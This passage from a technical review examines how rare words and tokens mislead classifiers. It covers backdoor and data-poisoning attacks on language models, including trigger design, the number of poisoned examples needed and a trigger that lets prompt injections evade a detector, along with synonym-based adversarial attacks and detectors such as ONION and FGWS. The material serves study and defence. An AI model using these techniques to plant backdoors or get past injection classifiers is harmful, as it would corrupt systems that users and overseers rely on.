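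The spurious score can rise without changing any predicted label, so the researchers also measured accuracy. On ordinary test images, accuracy hardly changed across the models, staying between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST and between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR10. When they added the pattern to every test image outside the target class, accuracy fell, and it fell further once the training set contained about 10 to 100 planted images. Not all of the drop came from the learned link, since strong noise also confused networks that had never seen it in training. One to three planted images were enough to shift probabilities, but it took ten or more to cause many extra errors.

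Yang and colleagues also tested a more natural clue using NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted both by object and by setting, such as autumn, grass or dim light. They removed every training photograph with a particular setting, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, ten photographs were enough to make a pretrained network significantly more likely to predict that object for other photographs with the same setting. With 100 photographs, the effect was significant in every trial that used grass or dim light.

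### Why the link forms and what weakens it

The researchers also analysed linear regression, where the problem has an exact solution. The labels are +1 and −1, and the pattern occurs only in examples labelled +1. For a rare pattern, solving their equations gives approximately

effect of the pattern = u × qs² / (qs² + σ² + λ)

where q is the share of training examples with the pattern, s is the pattern's strength, σ² is the variance of ordinary noise in the same part of the input, and λ is the strength of weight decay. The remaining term, u, is the part of the label that the genuine features leave unexplained.

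With three planted examples in 60,000 and s = 1, the pattern has half of its maximum effect if σ² + λ is 0.00005, and about 5% of it if σ² + λ is 0.001. With no noise and no weight decay, even a single example gives the pattern its full effect. Yang and colleagues don't claim that this analysis holds for neural networks, but it suggested two remedies to test: adding random noise to the training images, which raises σ², and increasing weight decay, which raises λ.

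At a well-chosen strength, both methods lowered the spurious score and improved accuracy on images with the pattern, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each training update, weakened the link only by making the network less accurate in general. None of the three methods removed the link completely.

Removing the planted images afterwards did not work either. The researchers took networks that had learned the strongest noise pattern and trained them for another 70 passes through the data without the planted images, but the spurious scores stayed about the same. None of the remaining images contained the pattern, so presumably nothing in the data weakened the link.

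This evidence is all about images, and only some of it applies to words. Like a planted pattern, a rare word looks the same each time and is missing from almost every other example. It could be even easier to learn in a model based on word counts, because its count is exactly zero in every text without it. That makes σ² zero, so only the penalty on large coefficients limits the word's influence.

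But the pattern that networks learned from three images covered the whole picture and partly hid the object. One word in a long review is more like a small mark, which the networks learned less readily. The image networks also made 70 passes through their training data, while people often fine-tune a pretrained language model for about three. The image results show that a network can learn a false clue from a few examples, but not how many examples a text classifier would need.

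### Rare words as hidden triggers

Most experiments that plant words in text come from computer security research, where a backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model produce an attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers also plant words to test explanation methods, because they know in advance which word should get a high score.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, altered a pretrained BERT so that a backdoor would survive when another user fine-tuned the model on clean data. Their triggers were meaningless strings such as "cf", each appearing fewer than 5,000 times in the Books corpus, a large collection often used for pretraining. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, adding one trigger made the model label every negative sentence positive. For one sentence about a "lifeless" film, the probability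 of "positive" rose from 0.10% to 100%. On sentences without a trigger, the model's accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for a BERT without the backdoor, so a user testing it on a standard test set would have seen almost nothing wrong.

The backdoor also got every offensive message past a toxicity classifier. It got only about 58% of spam emails past a spam filter, without noticeably harming the filter's ordinary performance. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam is harder to disguise because it repeats strong cues, such as get-rich-quick schemes. A rare word can therefore outweigh the other evidence in a sentence, but perhaps not the repeated cues in a long email.

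They give two reasons for choosing rare words as triggers. A common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor in ordinary texts, and the user would notice the errors. Fine-tuning would also tend to overwrite the link between a common word and the target label, because clean examples with the opposite label would contain the word. A word that hardly occurs in the fine-tuning data gets almost no updates, so the model keeps what it learned about it earlier. Ordinary test sets don't reveal the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

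Adding weight decay of 0.00001 during fine-tuning left the backdoor's success rate on SST-2 at 100%. This is compatible with the image results, because Yang and colleagues applied weight decay while the model was learning the link and tried a range of strengths. A higher learning rate cut the backdoor's success rate to 65%, but it also reduced ordinary accuracy to 90.1%.

The trigger can also be a meaningful word. Kurita and colleagues repeated the sentiment experiment with the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, and again flipped the classifier's label for every negative sentence. Such names are still rare in film reviews.

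Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested word frequency more directly in *ONION*. They planted rare, medium-frequency and high-frequency trigger words in the training data of an LSTM and of BERT. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's label to SST-2 test sentences containing a trigger (the attack success rate). The last column is for a backdoored BERT that the researchers then fine-tuned on clean data.

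| Trigger words | LSTM | BERT | BERT after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium frequency | 96% | 100% | 94% |
| High frequency | 58% | 93% | 66% |

High-frequency triggers worked least well, particularly in the LSTM and after clean fine-tuning. They also lowered the LSTM's ordinary accuracy from 79% to 71%. Rare and medium-frequency triggers differed very little, and on the study's other two datasets, medium-frequency triggers did at least as well as rare ones. It seems that a trigger has to be uncommon enough that clean examples don't contradict it, but making it even rarer doesn't help.

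The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency, though. A high-frequency word also appears in many clean texts with other labels, so it predicts the attacker's label less reliably in the training data. A model that simply learned these statistics would rely on it less.

### How many planted texts does it take?

Kurita and colleagues inserted triggers into half of the texts they used to create the backdoor, so their study doesn't show how few would have been enough. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) counted how many were needed to plant a backdoor in a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes a language model's behaviour without altering its original weights. People share adapters online, and *LoRATK* (2024) had already examined how shared adapters could spread backdoors.

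Lelle used adapters to turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, into a classifier that labels prompts as benign or as prompt injections, which are attempts to override a system's instructions. The clean training set had 546 examples. Lelle added more injections that began with a citation of an internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", and labelled them benign.

| Planted examples | Injections labelled benign when the trigger was added |
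|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 15 | 31% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 23 | 92% |
| 25 | 100% |

The figures for 15, 20 and 23 examples are averages over three training runs, and the other two come from single runs. At around 20 examples, the results varied a lot between runs, depending on which injections Lelle used and on the random starting point. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95% to 97% throughout.

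Lelle planted 25 examples, while Yang and colleagues needed only one to three images, but the gap shrinks when repetition during training is counted. Lelle trained for 200 steps with 16 examples each, or about 5.6 passes through the data. This gives around 140 presentations of the 25 planted texts, compared with 210 for three images over 70 passes. Repeating an example isn't equivalent to adding a different one, but the number of passes matters when comparing such results.

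Lelle then tested what the classifier had learned. With 50 planted examples, citations of other RFC documents set off the backdoor 96% of the time. Citations of other standards in the same format did so 17% of the time, and random rare phrases 3%. The classifier was reacting to "RFC" rather than to rare text in general.

Two further experiments suggest that models don't always rely on the rarest token. In an adapter for Llama 3.2 1B, another small model, the backdoor depended on the ordinary word "per", and almost any opening that started with it worked. Lelle also tried a longer trigger made mostly of common English words. With 25 planted examples, it succeeded 79% of the time on Qwen, so a rare token made the trigger easier to learn but wasn't necessary. Model size also mattered, as five planted examples had no effect on the 1.5-billion-parameter model but gave a 58% success rate on the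 7-billion-parameter version.

### Planted and natural links

These numbers probably overstate how quickly a classifier learns a naturally occurring link, because an attacker deliberately mislabels the planted texts. An injection labelled benign contradicts what the classifier has learned from other injections, so its error on that text is large, and learning the trigger is the easiest way to reduce it. In the logistic regression described earlier, such a text changes the trigger's coefficient about as much as any single text can.

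When a rare word occurs under only one label by chance, the labels are usually correct. In the six negative "lighthouse" reviews, words such as "dull" would already explain much of the label, so u in the formula for linear regression is small. Yang and colleagues kept the correct labels on their altered images, so their experiments are closer to chance occurrences in this respect.

A planted trigger also appears in texts that have nothing else in common, which makes it the only consistent clue. Natural rare words tend to appear alongside other words that the texts share. The six "lighthouse" reviews might all be about the same film and share its title and the names of its actors. The model could then rely partly on each of these words, which would make the reliance harder to find by looking at one word at a time.

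### Does more clean data dilute the link?

Larger datasets would offer some protection if a false link depended on the percentage of training data that supports it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. Each planted document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally otherwise.

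The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Doubling or halving the clean data for the two smaller model sizes also made little difference. The backdoor appeared once a model had trained on a certain number of planted documents, whatever their percentage of the data.

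This fits Kurita and colleagues' explanation for rare triggers. Clean text that never contains the trigger does little to weaken the link, so adding more of it has little effect. However, the figure of 250 doesn't apply directly to classifiers, because each document included 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish and the model learned from every token, while a labelled review provides only one label.

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to classification. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The success rate again depended mainly on the number of planted examples and changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

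In another experiment, more clean training did slowly weaken a backdoor whose trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The speed depended on how the researchers had mixed the planted examples into the data. They did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic's summary adds that the number of planted texts needed may not stay constant for models larger than 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviour. It also argues that defenders have an advantage, because attackers must commit to their planted texts before defenders inspect the data and the trained model.

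### Finding the trigger

Since triggers are often rare words with an unusually strong effect, Kurita and colleagues proposed scanning the vocabulary for them. The defender inserts each word into a sample of texts, measures how often the predicted label flips, and plots that rate against the word's frequency. The triggers for the sentiment and toxicity classifiers stood out as rare words with very high flip rates, but those for the spam filter, where the attack was weaker, were harder to spot. *WeDef* (2022) used a simple version of the scan as a baseline, treating a word as a trigger if it flipped the predicted labels of more than 90 of 100 clean texts. *TokenScanner* (2026) applies a related idea to adapters for image generators, checking how strongly an adapter responds to each token in the vocabulary.

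Such a scan could also find natural words that have too much influence. Not every flip would be an error, though, because a word such as "soporific" should change the classification of some faintly positive reviews, but not of enthusiastic ones. The scan misses triggers that work only as a combination of several words.

ONION looks for words that don't fit their context. It uses GPT-2, a general language model from 2019, to calculate a text's perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probabilities to the words in it. The suspicion score of the i-th word is

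fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the full text and pᵢ is its perplexity without that word. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier. In one example, Qi and colleagues inserted the trigger "mn" into a sentence about an actor's move from television to film. ONION deleted "mn", but also the harmless word "screen".

Across three datasets and five kinds of attack, ONION lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points, while accuracy on normal inputs fell by about one point. For BERT on SST-2 with rare triggers, the success rate fell from 100% to 38%. Success depended largely on whether the trigger remained in the sentence. In the 222 sentences where ONION failed to delete the trigger, the attack always succeeded, no matter which other words were removed. In the 690 sentences where ONION deleted it,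 the attack succeeded 18% of the time.

The method can also delete ordinary rare words, because language models tend to assign them low probability too. A filter like this could well delete "soporific" from the review in which it is the most informative word. ONION deleted at least one word from 29% of clean sentences, and most of the deleted words were rare. Accuracy was 90% on sentences that lost nothing and 83% on those that lost one word, although sentences with unusual words may be harder to classify anyway.

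ONION also relies on the trigger being out of place, since deleting odd words doesn't help when no single word is odd. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), which studies backdoors that respond to emotional style, tested ONION on a dataset of news articles. ONION reduced the success rate of one attack to between 26% and 50%, depending on the model, but left two others at 98% or higher.

Another approach is to change the text and watch how the prediction responds. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes RAP, a method that adds a specially constructed word to the text. The word sharply lowers the predicted probability for clean texts but barely changes it for texts with a trigger, because the trigger overrides everything else.

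Lelle's detector places 21 different openings in front of known injections and checks whether any of them makes the classifier answer "benign" unusually often. When some of the openings cited other RFC documents, it perfectly separated 30 adapters with planted examples from four clean ones, even without the exact trigger. Without any RFC citations, it missed four or five of the 30, depending on the statistic, all with fewer than 20 planted examples. Four clean adapters are too few to estimate its false-alarm rate. Lelle also tried to detect backdoors from the adapter's weights alone, which worked perfectly for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but not much better than chance for the 7-billion one.

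## Synonym attacks that swap common words for rarer ones

A synonym attack requires only the finished model, whereas planting a backdoor requires access to the training data or the model's weights. The attacker takes a text that the classifier labels correctly and replaces words with synonyms until the label changes. The result, called an adversarial example, should mean the same as the original to a human reader. The new words are often much rarer than the ones they replaced, which suggests that rare words easily mislead classifiers.

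Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, measured this pattern and built a detector around it. They attacked three sentiment classifiers (a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a CNN and an LSTM) on 2,000 IMDb reviews and the 1,821 test sentences of SST-2. They used four attacks:

- RANDOM picks words at random and replaces each with a random synonym from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.
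- PRIORITIZED also picks words at random, but uses the synonym that most reduces the model's confidence in the correct label.
- GENETIC keeps a pool of altered texts and improves them over several rounds. It takes its substitutes from neighbouring word embeddings.
- PWWS finds the most damaging WordNet synonym for each word, then ranks the possible replacements by that damage and by how important the original word was to the prediction.

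PWWS had no limit on the number of replacements. The other three could change up to 20% of the words, or about 45 in an average IMDb review.

### How much rarer the substitutes are

Mozes and colleagues counted how often each word occurred in the classifier's training set (for RoBERTa, the fine-tuning data) and took the natural logarithm of each count. A log frequency of 6.9 corresponds to about 990 occurrences, and 4.4 to about 80. The table shows the averages for attacks on RoBERTa with IMDb reviews. The model's accuracy was 93.4% without an attack.

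| Attack | Replaced words | Substitutes | Substitutes that occur in the training set | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANDOM | 7.6 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 87.3% |
| PRIORITIZED | 7.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 41.5% |
| GENETIC | 6.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 47.7% |
| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 41.0% |

With PWWS, a typical substitute was about 12 times as rare as the word it replaced. On IMDb, Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation) ranged from 1.0 for PWWS to 1.6 for RANDOM. By convention, 0.5 is a moderate effect and 0.8 a large one.

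Some substitutes never occurred in the training set, and these could have produced the whole gap, so the researchers repeated the comparison without them. On IMDb the effects were still large, at 0.9–1.3. On SST-2 they fell from 0.9–1.4 to 0.4–0.6. Missing words therefore accounted for much of the gap there. In the paper's examples, a missing word has a log frequency of zero. If the averages were calculated the same way, about half of RANDOM's substitutes on SST-2 were missing from the training set, compared with about a quarter on IMDb. These words may still have been in RoBERTa's pretraining data.

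Almost any way of swapping words for synonyms will make a text's words rarer on average, because most words in running text are common, while a thesaurus lists both common and rare synonyms. RANDOM has the largest gap of the four even though it ignores the model's output, so the gap doesn't show that the attacks target rare words. In a later and broader count, *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran six attacks on a CNN, an LSTM and BERT, and found that 91% of the successful adversarial examples had a lower average word frequency than the original. Without the corresponding figure for harmless random swaps, it is hard to say how much of that 91% is due to the models.

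### Detecting an attack by undoing it

The detector, frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), replaces rare words with common ones and checks whether the prediction changes. It has two thresholds, δ for word frequency and γ for the change in confidence, and works as follows:

1. Look up the log frequency of every word in the text. Words below δ are eligible for replacement.
2. For each eligible word, collect its WordNet synonyms and its six or eight nearest neighbours in a set of pretrained word embeddings.
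3. Take the most frequent of these candidates. If it is more frequent than the original word, swap it in.
4. Run the classifier on the text before and after the swaps. If its confidence in the original label has fallen by more than γ, flag the text as adversarial.

FGWS flags a text X if f(X)ᵧ − f(X′)ᵧ > γ, where X′ is the text after the swaps and the subscript y is the label the model gave X.

RoBERTa classified the SST-2 sentence "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" as positive with 0.999 confidence. PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", which changed the label to negative with 0.563 confidence. Both new words had frequencies below δ. The most frequent candidates to replace them happened to be "smart" and "sweet", so FGWS restored the original sentence, and confidence in the negative label fell to 0.001. FGWS compares the size of this drop, 0.562,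 with γ.

Mozes and colleagues chose δ by testing different values against PRIORITIZED on held-out texts, and set γ so that FGWS would flag no more than 10% of clean held-out texts. They measured detection with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are adversarial) and recall (the share of adversarial texts that are flagged). For RoBERTa on IMDb, F1 was highest against PRIORITIZED, the attack they had used for tuning, at 91.4%. It was 86.6% against RANDOM, 85.4% against GENETIC and 82.3% against PWWS. On SST-2 the scores were lower, between 67.7% and 80.3%. FGWS mostly did better than DISP, an earlier detector with two BERT models, although DISP did slightly better against RANDOM on SST-2.

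These scores apply when half of all texts are adversarial. In the best case, FGWS caught 92.0% of adversarial texts and wrongly flagged 9.3% of clean ones. At those rates, if only one text in a hundred were adversarial, FGWS would correctly flag 92 of 10,000 texts and wrongly flag about 920. With γ set to allow 1% to 5% false alarms, FGWS caught between 34% and 90% of the adversarial IMDb reviews, depending on the attack and the setting.

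The swaps also correct some of the predictions that attacks changed. On IMDb, they raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 41.0% to 75.4% under PWWS and from 41.5% to 85.9% under PRIORITIZED. The LSTM's accuracy under PWWS was only 1.6%, and FGWS raised it to 57.1%. A simpler method, which replaced only the words missing from the training set and chose their substitutes at random, raised it to 17.3%.

Applying the swaps to clean text lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on IMDb and 1.8 points on SST-2. The CNN lost 1.8 points on SST-2 and none on IMDb, while the LSTM lost 2.9 points on SST-2 and gained one on IMDb. Rare words therefore seem to matter little on average in ordinary reviews, which is consistent with the logistic regression that lost no accuracy without its rarest words.

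FGWS can still make bad replacements in individual texts, because neighbours in an embedding space aren't always synonyms. In a sentence about a skating video, it replaced "tony hawk" with "kevin pitch". In an enthusiastic review of a concert DVD, it replaced "wholeheartedly" with "disagree". Together with several other swaps, this changed the prediction from 99.4% positive to narrowly negative, and FGWS wrongly flagged the unaltered review as an attack.

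In one attack that FGWS missed, GENETIC flipped the label of a lukewarm horror review by changing a single word, "old", to "ancient". "Ancient" occurs about 160 times in the training set, far less often than "old" (about 3,100 times) but too often for FGWS to replace it. RoBERTa was only 71% confident in its original label, so a small change was enough.

### Does rarity itself mislead the model?

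FGWS restores accuracy, but this doesn't prove that the substituted words' rarity caused the errors. In the romantic comedy example, the swaps changed both the words' frequency and their meaning. "Odoriferous" is rarer than "sweet", but it also means smelly. Putting "sweet" back would correct the prediction whether the rarity or the change in meaning had caused the error.

The RANDOM and PRIORITIZED attacks both choose the words to replace at random, and on IMDb their substitutes are about equally rare, with average log frequencies of 3.4 and 3.6. Yet RoBERTa's accuracy is 87.3% under RANDOM and 41.5% under PRIORITIZED. On SST-2, both averages are 2.1, and the accuracies are 87.2% and 68.9%. Rarity alone therefore can't explain why these attacks work, and which of the available synonyms the attack selects matters far more.

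Random rare synonyms do some damage all the same, especially to the older models:

| Model | IMDb accuracy, no attack | IMDb accuracy under RANDOM | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 93.4% | 87.3% | 6.1 |
| CNN | 86.0% | 73.0% | 13.0 |
| LSTM | 83.1% | 64.7% | 18.4 |

The accuracies without an attack come from the full test set of 25,000 reviews, and those under attack come from the sample of 2,000. Chance differences between the two should be below about two points, so they don't explain the drops. The drops are inflated, however, because the researchers altered only the reviews that a model had classified correctly, so a swap could turn a right answer into a wrong one but never the reverse. WordNet also lists synonyms for every sense of a word, so a synonym chosen at random often has the wrong meaning. In one review, PWWS changed "check it out" to "stop it out".

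If rare words were particularly good at misleading a model, an attack that picks synonyms by the damage they do (PRIORITIZED) should end up with rarer words than one that picks at random (RANDOM). The word frequencies in the paper's appendix fit this pattern for the LSTM and CNN, but not for RoBERTa. Among substitutes that occur in the IMDb training set, the average log frequency for the LSTM was 4.4 under RANDOM and 3.2 under PRIORITIZED, or roughly 80 occurrences against 25. For the CNN it fell from 4.4 to 3.9, and for RoBERTa it was 4.4 under both attacks. On SST-2, the gap was again largest for the LSTM and absent for RoBERTa, but the LSTM and CNN gaps were smaller than on IMDb.

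This would make sense if the LSTM and CNN had learned chance links between words and labels, which are more likely for rare words. An attack that searches for the most damaging synonyms would then find those linked to the wrong label. Words that never occur in training can't have such links, and PRIORITIZED used them less than RANDOM did. On SST-2, they made up about 47% of the substitutes for the LSTM under RANDOM and 32% under PRIORITIZED, estimated from the averages as before. RoBERTa may have learned enough about rare words in pretraining that a few misleading reviews affected it less. Mozes and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the rare synonyms could also have been worse matches in meaning.

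Lu and colleagues tested this more directly by randomly substituting words in each IMDb test review to make two copies, one with a lower average word frequency than the original and one with a higher one. A CNN was about as confident in the correct label for the higher-frequency copies as for the originals, but less confident for the lower-frequency ones. Because the substitutions weren't chosen to mislead the model, the result suggests that rarer words do lower a CNN's confidence. A difference in meaning could also explain the result, since nobody checked whether readers found the two kinds of copy equally faithful to the original.

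An attack can also produce a rare combination of words. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, an attack changes "impressed by" to "stunning by". "Stunning" occurs more often in the training set than "impressed" (22 times against 6), but the pair "stunning by" never occurs there. FGWS would not catch this swap because it checks the frequency of each word separately. Across their attacks, 93.5% of adversarial examples had a lower average word-pair frequency than the originals, a slightly larger share than for single words.

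Mozes and colleagues also tried allowing only substitutes that were as frequent as the original word. This weakened the attacks substantially, but they describe the experiment as preliminary and give no figures. The restriction left the attacks with fewer synonyms to choose from, which would have weakened them even if frequency played no role. A fairer comparison would have included an attack limited to the same number of synonyms, chosen at random regardless of frequency.

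### Substitutions that people write

People can also flip a label by swapping words, without relying on a thesaurus. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had 43 crowd workers alter 170 IMDb reviews one word at a time. The workers saw RoBERTa's prediction after each change and had to preserve both the sentiment and the grammar. They flipped the label in 48.8% of the reviews, more than GENETIC (38.2%) but far less than an attack called TextFooler (99.4%). Other people who read the flipped reviews judged that only 58% kept their original sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's. The workers needed an average of 10.9 queries to the model, while some automated attacks need thousands.

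*Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) examines word frequencies in altered reviews that had kept their sentiment. People's substitutes were also rarer than the words they replaced, but only by a factor of about 1.8 (0.6 on the log scale, d = 0.2). Substitutes from four automated attacks were rarer by a factor of 4.5 to 12 (1.5 to 2.5 on the log scale, d = 0.5 to 0.8). Fooling RoBERTa therefore does not require large drops in frequency, which may come mainly from the way algorithms find synonyms.

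The same analysis found that substitutes were no rarer in successful attempts than in failed ones, which is evidence against rarity being what fooled the model. The average frequency gap between original and substitute words was 0.5 in successful human-written reviews and 0.6 in failed ones. For GENETIC it was 1.4 and 1.5, and for BAE, an attack that uses BERT to propose the new words, 1.9 and 2.0. In the human attempts, however, the substitutes in successful reviews were further in meaning from the original words, with a word-embedding distance of 0.52 compared with 0.44 in failed reviews. The dataset is small, and only about 50 of the human-written reviews both fooled the model and kept their sentiment.

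The main rival explanation for the automated attacks' success is also that they change the text's meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge individual word substitutions from four attacks on BERT. From these judgements and a probability calculation, they estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks failed to preserve meaning. They concluded that the attacks succeed mostly because they give the model bad text.

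That is compatible with 93% of TextFooler reviews keeping their sentiment, because the two studies measured different things. A reader can tell that a long review is positive even if several of its words no longer make sense. A classifier that gets such a review wrong has still made a mistake, but a more forgivable one than misclassifying a faithful paraphrase.

### Detectors that don't use word frequency

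*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) describes a detector that outperforms FGWS without looking for rare words, which suggests that rarity is not the key to these attacks. The method makes 25 copies of a text and replaces 60% to 80% of the words in each with random synonyms, exempting only the most common words. It adds up the classifier's outputs for the 25 copies and flags the text if the winning label differs from the original prediction. For RoBERTa on IMDb, its average F1 against five attacks was 96.3%, compared with 91.6% for FGWS.

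The method works because adversarial examples are fragile. An attack searches for a set of words that together push the text just over the boundary between two labels, and almost any disturbance can push it back. Wang and colleagues showed this with a CNN trained on AG News, a dataset of news articles on four topics. When they replaced a random 40% of the words with the unknown token, the CNN still classified more than 90% of the clean texts correctly, and it recovered the right label for about half of the adversarial ones. FGWS may work partly for this reason, and not only because it focuses on rare words.

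They also tested attackers who know about the detector and can attack it together with the classifier. FGWS had kept the CNN's accuracy on AG News at 76% to 80% against attackers who didn't know about it, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 51% against those who did, not far above the 35% to 44% without any detector. Randomised substitution kept it at 81% to 89%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attackers switched to more common words. If so, common words fool this CNN nearly as well as rare ones, which is hard to reconcile with the weakened attacks in the equal-frequency experiment. But the attackers may also have exploited the detector's own mistakes by inserting words that FGWS would replace with something misleading.

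FGWS also does worse against attacks whose substitutes are chosen more carefully. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) found this for BAE and for a version of TextFooler with stricter rules on grammar and meaning, and Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) confirmed it for BERT on three datasets in *RTD-Guard*. In their tests, FGWS had an AUC of about 91% against PWWS but only 70% to 72% against BAE. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random adversarial text a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. BAE uses BERT to propose words that fit the context but aren't necessarily synonyms, so its substitutes may be too common for FGWS to detect, or may differ so much in meaning that a synonym can't undo the damage.

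Zhu and colleagues' own detector uses ELECTRA, a language model pretrained to spot replaced words, to find the five tokens that seem most out of place in a text. It then masks them and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. Its AUC against BAE was about 98%. In clean sentences, the tokens it selects are typically names, other rare words and connecting words, and masking them has little effect on the prediction. This is further evidence that a BERT classifier seldom bases its decision on an unusual word in ordinary text.

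Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, retested FGWS on BERT, ALBERT, a CNN and an LSTM. Its F1 against PWWS and TextFooler ranged from 0.64 to 0.91. Their own detector, which masks each word in turn and fills the gap with a language model, scored higher in 15 of 16 comparisons on AG News and IMDb. FGWS scored lowest for the LSTM on IMDb, even though PRIORITIZED had found the rarest substitutes for that model. Perhaps an LSTM is so easy to fool that attacks often succeed before they need a very rare word.

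Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, measured fragility inside RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, by masking single words and recording how far the model's internal representation of the text moved. It moved about 1.9 times as far for adversarial texts as for clean ones, and the ratio was almost the same whether they masked the most important words or random ones. The instability thus seems to belong to the whole text, not just the few words the attacker inserted.

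All of these tests, including those from 2025 and 2026, used classifiers from the BERT generation or older. It is unclear how well FGWS would work for a current large language model. It would also be awkward to apply, because a model that classifies reviews from a written instruction has no labelled training set in which to count words. The counts would have to come from its pretraining data, which most developers keep private. Word frequency still seems to matter to such models in other ways. *Adam's Law* (2026) proposes that, when two phrasings have the same meaning, the more frequent one works better both in prompts and as fine-tuning data. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), which compares language models on pairs of sentences with controlled word frequencies, reports that they are robust to rare words in some cases and fragile in others.

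## Barely trained tokens in large language models

Words are almost never out of vocabulary for a large language model, because its tokenizer can build any string from smaller pieces. But the tokenizer's vocabulary may contain a token that hardly ever occurs in the text the model trains on. The model has a vector for such a token but has learned little or nothing about what it means.

A model's vocabulary can contain barely trained tokens because developers usually build the tokenizer first, from a smaller collection of text than the one they later use to train the model. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a model for programming code whose data is public, to a single document in the tokenizer's data. The document showed how long a Java variable name can be by repeating a run-together string of mock Latin. The resulting tokens almost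 never appeared in the model's training data.

Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments of longer tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2's tokenizer has a token for the username "TheNitromeFan" and another for "TheNitrome", an intermediate step towards it. The fragment hardly ever appears when ordinary text is tokenized, because the tokenizer merges it into the full name.

### Finding the tokens from the model's weights

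Developers rarely publish how often each token occurred in training, so Land and Bartolo looked for signs of token frequency in the model's weights. A language model has an input vector for each token, which represents the token when it appears in the input, and an output vector, used to calculate the probability of producing it. Some models use the same vector for both.

In models with separate input and output vectors, the best clue that a token was barely trained is the length of its input vector. A training step changes this vector only if the token appears in that batch, except that weight decay typically shrinks every vector slightly at each step. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, a vector that gets no other updates shrinks to about 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps. Very short vectors therefore usually belong to tokens that rarely or never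 appeared in the training text.

Output vectors behave differently, because the model calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every step. Training lowers the probability of all the wrong answers, so tokens that are never the right answer all get pushed in roughly the same direction. For models with shared vectors, Land and Bartolo average the vectors of some tokens known to be unused, which gives a reference vector u. They then compute each token's cosine distance from it:

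distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

where e is the token's own vector. A distance near zero suggests that the token was hardly trained.

The researchers then checked the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary by prompting. They wrote repetitive prompts that make a model very likely to repeat an ordinary token, and confirmed a token as under-trained if the model's probability of producing it stayed below 1% on every prompt. The table shows some results.

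| Model | Vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

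Land and Bartolo report that under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary. GPT-NeoX has very few, probably because its developers used the same dataset to build the tokenizer and train the model. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data, has three times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL.

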